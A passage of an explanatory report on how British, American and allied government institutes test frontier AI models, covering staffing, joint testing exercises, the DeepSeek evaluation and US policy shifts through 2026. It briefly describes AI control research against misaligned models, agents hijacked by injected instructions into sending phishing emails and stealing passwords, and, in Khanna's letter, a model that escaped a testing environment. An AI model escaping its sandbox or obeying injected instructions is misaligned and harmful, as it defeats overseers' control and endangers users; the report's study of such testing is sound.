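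Burns's removal shows that political backing can matter more than expertise in choosing who leads an institute. It is much weaker evidence of whether he would have been good at the job, because he had only four days, too little time to change CAISI's testing.

### Whether laboratory experience earns access

One benefit of hiring from the laboratories should be technical skill. A tester who has trained models is more likely to recognise when a low score comes from a bad prompt or a broken tool, and to know which version of a model to ask the developer for. The New York Times reports that UK AISI's researchers aren't told how companies train their top models. Testers who have trained models themselves can fill some of the gaps.

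The knowledge that recruits bring from the laboratories becomes outdated. Someone who left OpenAI in 2023 knows how it trained models that year, but may not know how it trains them now. The institute therefore still has to ask the companies' current testers for help, and it has to keep hiring to stay up to date.

The second supposed benefit is trust. Handing over an unreleased model with its safeguards off is risky, and a company may find this easier if it knows the people receiving it. The AI Security Institute seems to agree that reputation matters. In its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement of June 2026, it asks for someone with the credibility to deal directly with frontier laboratories and the independence that a public institution needs. Candidates must also have a substantial body of frontier AI research, but they need not have worked at a laboratory.

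The history of access gives the trust argument only limited support. The laboratories promised early access in May 2023, several months before Leung or Irving joined, so those hires can't explain the promise. They could still explain why companies later kept it, but personal connections evidently weren't enough at OpenAI, which had reportedly not provided a model before release by the spring of 2024, about half a year after its former governance lead became the institute's chief technology officer.

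In April 2026, Anthropic gave the institute access to Mythos while Beaumont, a former intelligence official, was its director. Anthropic may have trusted the technical staff below him or valued his security background, but the institute didn't need a former laboratory employee at its head to get the model. In the United States, the center signed new testing agreements in May, weeks after Burns's removal. The companies may have already been negotiating these agreements, but his removal didn't make them withdraw.

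Companies' statements rarely mention who works at an institute. Mitchell reports in *SCOOP* that after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's new models over their hacking abilities, Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This suggests another reason to cooperate. Because the testers work for the state, their favourable judgment can help a company that is in trouble with the government. But a public statement may not give a company's full reasons, and the verdict would have been less useful to Anthropic if people had thought CAISI's researchers incompetent.

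The most widely adopted methods did not come mainly from former laboratory staff. Inspect's lead developer, J.J. Allaire, had worked in data-analysis software, while the time-horizon metric came from METR and Cybench came from Stanford. Davies had not made a career at a laboratory before joining the red team.

Former laboratory staff may have mattered more in research on risks for which companies had no defences yet. Irving describes the institute's early work on AI control, which tries to keep a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned. No developer had such protections when the work began, so the institute's researchers split into two teams, one simulating a defence and the other attacking it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that review a model's activity after the fact. The institute was studying the problem before these companies deployed their monitors, but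 other researchers were also working on control, and Irving doesn't claim that the institute caused the change.

Laboratory experience probably makes the institutes better at some kinds of testing, and it may help them keep a company's trust. It doesn't seem necessary for gaining access or developing influential methods. The case that expertise in general is necessary is much stronger, since Allaire and Davies are experts too.

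### Shared outlook and the return to industry

Critics of hiring from the laboratories worry that new staff will think like the companies they are supposed to test. Irving is enthusiastic about the institute, but his account gives this worry some support. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a company. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks companies' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

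An institute whose staff share the companies' blind spots might run excellent tests for the dangers that companies already recognise and overlook the rest. Irving's change of mind came from working somewhere else, which suggests that leaving a company can help correct this. People who give up most of their pay to join a government are unlikely to be the companies' most loyal employees, and at the institute they work alongside academics and intelligence officials who never shared the companies' habits.

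Financial interests are a more concrete problem. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the agreement he made when he took charge of the Taskforce in June 2023. He sold his holdings in Anthropic and two other AI companies within the Taskforce's scope, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged not to gain personally from his shares in a fourth, Stability AI. The agreement fixed the sale price at the holdings' value on the day he became chair, so he couldn't profit from any later increase.

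This was a real financial sacrifice. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and the New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a $100,000 stake from the beginning of 2023 would be worth $22.5 million, before allowing for dilution from new shares.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses. He remains a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but takes no part in its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. The agreement exempts economic interests he holds as a passive minority investor in a collective fund. A researcher who left a laboratory with shares could have a similar conflict, but the agreement covers only Hogarth, and his public declaration doesn't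 include how the institute handles such cases.

Selling shares doesn't remove the prospect of a future job, which may matter more for technical staff. A researcher on a 24-month appointment will soon need another post, and might hesitate to embarrass the companies whose models they test, because those companies are among the most likely employers. The special recruitment route that helps the institute attract experts may make this problem worse.

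British rules restrict what officials can do after they leave, but the restrictions vary a good deal. DSIT lists two of its AI officials who moved to Anthropic in 2025, neither of whom it identifies as a member of the institute:

- Daisy McGregor, deputy director for international AI policy, joined Anthropic's policy division less than three weeks after leaving. The department barred her from contact with the government for three months, and from certain kinds of lobbying for a year. It still allowed her to work on Anthropic's agreement with the British government.
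- James Lowe, head of AI engineering, joined Anthropic's technical staff the day after he left. The department told him not to use privileged information and to keep out of commercial discussions that could involve his new employer while he was still in government. It listed no waiting period and no ban on lobbying.

The difference makes some sense, because policy officials' contacts are more useful for lobbying than engineers' contacts. But an engineer who tested unreleased models could know about a competitor's weaknesses, and a ban on using this knowledge is hard to enforce once they have started the new job.

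The published record covers only senior civil service grades and their equivalents. Many researchers would never appear in it, so it can't show how often the institute's own staff make such a move. The department's next list (DSIT, 2026) names four people who left between January and March, none of them for a frontier laboratory.

Secondments may be another gap in the exit rules, which deal with people who leave government. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, hired the senior official in charge of the government's AI programme and then lent them straight back to their old job. The case didn't involve a laboratory or UK AISI, but UK AISI also takes people on secondment.

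Moves from the institute to the laboratories can also do some good, because a former institute tester would know how government tests work and could persuade colleagues to adopt them. But testers might also go easy on a future employer. Outsiders could not tell which happens more often without knowing where the institute's technical staff go next and which companies they had been testing.

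## Joint testing by the international network

An international network links the UK and US institutes with eight similar bodies. Some members have run the same tests on the same models, which can show how much a score depends on the team that produced it.

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the think tank CSIS. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. They first met in San Francisco that November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI. Germany and Italy were potential members, but neither has joined.

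The network has published three joint testing exercises. Nearly all the models had open weights and all seem to have been released already, so the members could test them without asking a laboratory for special access.

### One model, three teams

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that they wanted to find out what goes wrong when governments test together. They knew that two of the benchmarks, on school mathematics and reading comprehension, were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

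| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, final result | Reading (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

In mathematics, Singapore and the US gave the model the same eight worked examples but got results 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore had recorded more than two and a half times as many wrong answers before the correction as after it, and a team working alone might easily have published the lower score.

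The differences in reading came from deliberate choices. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans had it reason step by step and spent more time refining a detailed prompt. The score, F1, combines precision (how much of the model's answer belongs in the correct one) and recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

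If the correct answer is two words long and the model puts both words in a six-word sentence, its recall is 1, its precision is one third, and its F1 is 0.5, even though the answer is correct. A prompt that asks for short answers can therefore raise the score without improving comprehension, which may explain part of the American lead.

The British and American reading scores were 9.4 points apart, although their error margins were only 0.4 and 0.3 points. The margins reflect chance variation under one set of instructions, so they don't include the effect of changing the instructions. Someone who saw only one institute's score would have been far too confident in it.

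The US also ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which tested safeguards in ten languages and was published at the Paris summit in February 2025. Members translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran them all through two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not, and people at the institutes then labelled the answers themselves.

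*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. Privacy was an exception, where the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in the best other language.

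The judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. They disagreed most often when a model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what kind of sample was needed and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer thought the detail would help someone run the test.

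The disagreement in Japanese was larger than most of the differences in safety between languages, so a tester who relied on the judge alone could easily rank the languages wrongly. The human labels were also imperfect, because most languages had few reviewers and reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Some of the 18.9% may be due to strict Japanese reviewers.

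Translation caused problems that no grader could fix. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that machine translation kept drifting into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. Its reviewers judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T.S. Eliot's works expired in 2016, so a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested whether the model would help break the law.

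The UK led a separate set of hacking tests, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This time the members agreed on prompts in advance and used Inspect for everything, which they found saved time when comparing results. This was a sensible response to the pilot, although agreeing on one prompt also hides how much the score depends on it.

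### Agents and their settings

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and the UK led tests on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two models in Singapore's tests behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%, far less often than the chatbots in the second exercise.

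These rates somewhat exaggerate the danger, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools, as well as by carrying out even part of a malicious request. In English, agents made some execution error in about 30% of harmless tasks. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which could break the tool. With 156 tasks per language, a pass rate of 46% has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

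Automated grading was also worse than in the chatbot tests. One automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. They sometimes passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, while human reviewers marked it down for the part it had already done.

In the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They changed one setting at a time and analysed the results with a UK AISI statistical model that estimates the effects of tasks, AI models and settings together. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. One model solved about 68% of Intercode but only about 11% of Cybench. Changing the prompt had no significant effect. Removing one of the agents' tools didn't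 either, because the agents found simple ways to work without it.

This seems to contradict the pilot, where the team with the most elaborate prompt scored more than nine points higher than another team. The results may differ because a hacking agent is scored on finding an exact string, so it gets no credit for phrasing its answer well.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for only one of the two models. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, that model tried many more distinct actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39%. Running each task ten times instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty.

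The same model used up its token budget in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the budget to 5 million tokens hardly helped because the model kept repeating ideas that had already failed. Both models stopped improving before 1 million tokens. This is no longer true of the best models of 2026, which improve a great deal with larger budgets.

Reading the transcripts also showed that faults in the benchmark caused some failures that anyone looking only at the scores would have blamed on the models. One Intercode prompt told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, neither model could download a file it needed from inside the sandbox, and both failed every time.

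### A new name and fewer tests

The network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, at a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the network's coordinator. The new name omits "safety", as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

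The official accounts don't say who proposed the change. American pressure is a plausible explanation, because the US center had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also lists CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence. But the British institute had dropped the word even earlier, so the UK may not have needed much persuading.

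The network's work changed along with its name. Its second and third joint exercises had tested whether models would help with crimes, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The network now mainly produces advice on how to test.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026, the network published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out:

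- Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they design or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- The set-up should fit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- Testers should check the quality of their results even when resources are limited, for example by reading transcripts.
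- A report should describe each evaluation separately, including how the testers elicited the model's abilities.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should come with estimates of uncertainty, and test conditions should resemble real use.
- Evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures.

Few competent testers would object to any of these. They don't require anyone to test a particular model, meet a deadline or publish a result, so a laboratory could accept all eight and change very little. Still, members from ten governments agreed on them, and the joint exercises gave those members practical reasons to care about several.

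They left open whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm, what testers should do first when money and time are short, which information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

Three members published answers around the network's July meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France recommended identifying the decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous datasets and jailbreak details. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions and judging both the outcome and how the system reaches it.

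The members of the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, also completed their first joint guide, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run automated tests of a model's abilities, and it leaves agents and safeguards to other publications. It is much more specific than the February statement. For example, it recommends splitting a benchmark into a handful of tasks for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. UK AISI already kept practice tasks separate from real ones in its own tests.

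Splitting a small benchmark makes its final score less precise. Of Cybench's 40 tasks, only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score. If success rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 35 points, as in the earlier example, a score on ten tasks has a standard error of about 11 points, compared with 5.5 for all 40. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks in each part usually matters more.

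### Who sets the methods

Much of the network's guidance comes from the two largest institutes. The July guide builds mainly on a NIST publication and refers readers to UK AISI's work on elicitation. NIST says the February consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including a draft guide that CAISI had already released for comment. The hacking tests in the third exercise used the US version of Cybench, along with British software and statistics, even though the US didn't take part.

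Singapore is the best counterexample, since it led or co-led all three exercises. In the two multilingual ones, it wrote the annotation guides, led the analysis and ran the main tests on its own software, Moonshot. The July guide mentions Moonshot alongside Inspect and repeatedly cites Singapore's starter kit for testing applications, which covers practical choices such as whether it is more important for a company's hiring tool to avoid missing good candidates or to filter out weak ones. Japan had a smaller part in shaping the methods. It co-led the second exercise, and a Japanese research institute supplied one of the three sets of prompts.

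The eighth point of the February statement, on languages and cultures, closely matches what Singapore and Japan had been testing. The idea was not theirs alone, since the US had also tested languages in the pilot, but Singapore and Japan did the most to turn it into a method. That work did not require unreleased models. The smaller institutes have mostly adopted British and American methods for testing hacking and other dangerous abilities.

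Australia contributed expertise it already had by drawing on researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It ran its own tests in both later exercises. Canada translated prompts, reviewed answers and wrote the analysis for Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises.

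Adan and colleagues argue that taking part doesn't give an institute control. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's role grew from reviewing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues conclude that participants should get direct access to models and lead at least one part of each exercise.

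Their evidence on the division of work is strong, but they acknowledge that it can't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. They also point out that automated grading of agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages of people with the least control over the tools. In the second exercise, however, the automated grader disagreed with people most often in Japanese, the language of a co-leader, and Kiswahili was among the languages it graded more reliably.

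The proposed remedy wouldn't depend much on the laboratories. A Kenyan team that wanted to run its own fraud tests on open-weight models like the ones in these exercises would mainly need computing power and staff time, which other governments could help pay for.

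## The US center under two administrations

The US center has kept the same parent agency and nearly the same budget, while its political support has fluctuated. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with five leading American developers and was their official contact in the government. Within weeks, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its results.

### From safety institute to standards center

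In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the center's first agreements, promising its parent agency, NIST, access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements didn't provide for telling the public about the tests and didn't include other frontier companies. The center published the results of joint tests with its British counterpart later that year, but because the agreements didn't require this, a later administration could stop publishing without breaking them.

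President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. That order had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The repeal therefore left the government more dependent on what companies chose to share. The institute survived, even though the same order had led to its creation.

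On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes CAISI's primary role as "more or less the same", with the center still evaluating models, working with companies on voluntary agreements and standards, and coordinating testing with other agencies.

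Some of the center's work was new. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries. He also told it to defend American technology against burdensome regulation by other governments. This is an unusual task for a testing body, because staff who argue abroad that American models need little regulation have a reason to hope their own tests find little wrong with them. That gives foreign readers a reason to be wary of the results, though it doesn't mean that anyone altered them.

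### Guidance on misuse and on measurement

The center's guidance also changed. The main document of the Biden years was NIST AI 800-1, a draft on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models. The institute published a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, in the last days of the administration. The draft recommends that developers anticipate how someone could misuse a model, protect its weights from theft, measure the risk, manage that risk before they release the model, and be open about what they found.

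NIST AI 800-2, the draft on automated benchmark tests that the center opened for comment in early 2026, is much less demanding of companies. It covers how any tester should choose a benchmark, run it and report the result. Neither draft is binding, but a developer that followed the first might have to postpone a release, whereas following the second would only require more careful testing.

The change fits an administration that didn't want to tell companies when to release their products, and it suits NIST's tradition of measurement. The narrower guidance also seems to have been useful abroad, since the international network's July 2026 guide builds mainly on a NIST publication. Testers in Tokyo or Nairobi can use advice on running a benchmark without taking a position on American politics.

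### The DeepSeek evaluation

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations. On 30 September, CAISI published its evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Lutnick promoted the evaluation as "groundbreaking". CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test the models because DeepSeek releases them with open weights.

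NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* explains the design. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others private ones that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. All seven models are now old, but the results show what the center chose to measure and how the administration presented it:

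- In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best.
- One American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.
- Agents that ran on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
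- When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The jailbreak result is the easiest to interpret, because CAISI reported both rates and the gap is very large. CAISI also made the comparison fair by using DeepSeek's most secure model. But a determined criminal can often train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so strong safeguards would have offered only limited protection. The hijacking result matters more to honest users, because their own hijacked agent can send out their passwords.

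The announcement's other figures are harder to interpret. "Over 20% more tasks" could be a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. If the American model solved 60% of the tasks, DeepSeek's would have solved at most 50% in the first case and 40% in the second. A ratio of 12 could mean that agents obeyed 1% and 12% of the malicious instructions, or 6% and 72%. The claim about cost depends on a single American model, and a company that runs the weights on its own computers would have different costs.

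The test of political narratives looked only for those of the Chinese government. It can show that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese propaganda more often than American models do, but not whether American models have a bias of their own.

Lutnick went well beyond these results when he said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The only foreign models CAISI had tested came from one Chinese company. A reader could reasonably suspect that an agency ordered to assess "adversary" AI would look hardest for faults in that AI.

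The best protection against such bias is that outsiders can check the work. Anyone can download the same DeepSeek models and run the public benchmarks on them, though not the private ones. Very few people can do this with an unreleased American model. The political framing therefore damages the credibility of the DeepSeek evaluation less than it would damage that of a favourable report on a closed model from a company the administration liked.

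Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited the evaluation the following June in a letter to the administration about CAISI, in which he argued that the country's capacity to evaluate frontier AI would only become more critical.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's existing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under "updated MOUs". Officials had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. The Axios article, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

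By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of the government could take part in the tests and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the center convenes on AI and national security.

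The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which is an advantage over the early British arrangement that kept classified information out of the tests. In a classified environment, an expert can ask a model directly about a dangerous virus and compare the answer with secret government information.

NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. It doesn't list public reporting as a purpose. The agreements formally gave the center most of what an institute could want from the laboratories, but the public had no right to see the results.

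The announcement soon disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that by the following Monday the Commerce Department's page showed an error message, and that the link later led to the center's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. In June, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, cited people familiar with the matter who said White House officials had told the center to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order.

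### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the main work on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The order requires them to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but does not mention CAISI.

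The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

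The order put others in charge of much of CAISI's cyber testing. Some officials complained to colleagues that the order assigned a new group work the center was already doing, according to the Journal's sources. The order's benchmarks cover only hacking, not the biological and chemical risks that Lutnick had told the center to study a year earlier.

On 3 August, the White House said that the framework was final but didn't release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The same day, five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box" process and asked the administration for an unclassified account of its policy on limiting access to advanced models (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). They argued that customers who can't predict when the government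 will cut off an American model may switch to Chinese ones. They wanted a statutory framework with rules that companies and their customers could read.

The US center has as good a reason as its British counterpart to keep test questions secret. A developer that had seen them could also train its model to do badly if a high score would bring more scrutiny. But the government could still publish its general method, the kinds of ability it measures and the names of the models it has tested.

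Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. UK AISI's misconfigured router and faulty prompt show that competent testers make such errors. The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

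An extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window, though the federation considers this manageable. The proposal would probably make the results more accurate, but it would do much less for the public, who would have to trust two secret assessments instead of one.

Classified testing also depends on companies' consent. The NSA has far more power and prestige than CAISI, but under this order it too tests only what a company agrees to show it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

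### The end of publication

In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the order, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was working closely together. Transformer also reported that the administration had stopped the reports.

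The center kept testing models and working with other agencies, but it had lost influence to officials who wanted security agencies to have a larger role. It also couldn't rely on support from those who favoured lighter oversight. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the deployment of new models.

If the halt was only meant to last until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August. In November, the Associated Press story on ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. But the halt may not have been complete. In July, CAISI joined UK AISI in assessing Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that deals with China, asked Lutnick why the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no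 longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, a narrower complaint than a total stop (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

The DeepSeek report had highlighted those findings less than a year earlier, and the president's own plan had required the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models. In his letter, Khanna (2026) quotes a finding from British and American evaluations of a model that attempted offensive cyber operations, and adds that the same model escaped from a testing environment in August.

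Khanna linked the missing findings to the center's lack of a permanent director. Chris Fall resigned in July, three months after the White House removed Collin Burns. An agency without a permanent director might well drop a politically sensitive topic, because nobody has the standing to defend it. But the vacancy can't explain the wider halt, which began in June while Fall was still in office.

This history suggests that access and official status are not enough to create an evaluation norm. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations, but most seem to have stayed private. No law required anyone to use its methods, and the system cards that Transformer examined credited it with no findings. The center may have led to many improvements in private, since its agreements encourage them. But when its work is unpublished, other testers can't copy the methods and customers can't ask companies to match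 the results.

Other testers have used the work the center published, such as the NIST guidance behind the international network's guide. That work depended on technical skill and very little on privileged access. The administration left the center its staff, agreements and access to models, but the halt took away the means by which the center had influenced people outside the government.

A supporter of the halt could reply that a testing agency's job is to inform the government, and that norms are not essential. This argument has some merit when a model can break into real organisations, because criminals can use public scores to decide which model to look for. But the people defending those organisations need the scores too, as the NCSC's warning to British organisations after Zero Energy showed. Under the halt, American companies would have to get such warnings from the laboratories,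 foreign governments or private briefings.

### A new name and a line to the White House

In September 2026, President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the agencies adopted the term. By the end of the month, NIST's general web page on AI, first published in 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. The center also added the phrase to its name, becoming CAISSI. The term seems to be the president's preferred name for AI in general, rather than a reference to machines far beyond human ability.

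Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists four leaders, none of them from the center: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office.

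In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The story didn't name the office, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. CAISSI still had no permanent leader, so the head of NIST was also its acting director.

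Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could politicise decisions about hacking and biological weapons, or soften findings that might upset the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider move to treat model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

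The center's recent history supports the critics, because the White House had already removed a director, and officials had withdrawn an announcement and halted the reports. But this all happened while the center still answered to the Commerce Department in the ordinary way. The old arrangement had given it little protection, so the new reporting line may change less than the critics fear.

Others told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Greater prominence is plausible. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June, the center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles had much more. Testers with direct access to the White House would at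 least have a better chance of being heard before the next such decision.

Britain also moved its institute closer to the head of government, without stopping it from publishing awkward results. UK AISI joined the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and in November it reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest cyber range. But the British government announced the transfer publicly, and the institute had a large budget and a permanent chief executive. An informal arrangement has no published terms, so it is hard for Congress or anyone else to know who gave an instruction or to object to it. The US center's independence will probably depend more on whether it can publish again than on which office its staff deal with.

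### Money, and OpenAI's interest in it

More funding is less likely, because Congress sets the center's budget and the White House can only ask. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology official, already supports an increase. In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to write the center into law with $20 million a year, twice its current funding. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. According to Transformer, a procedural rule limiting what such bills can authorize also stood in the way.

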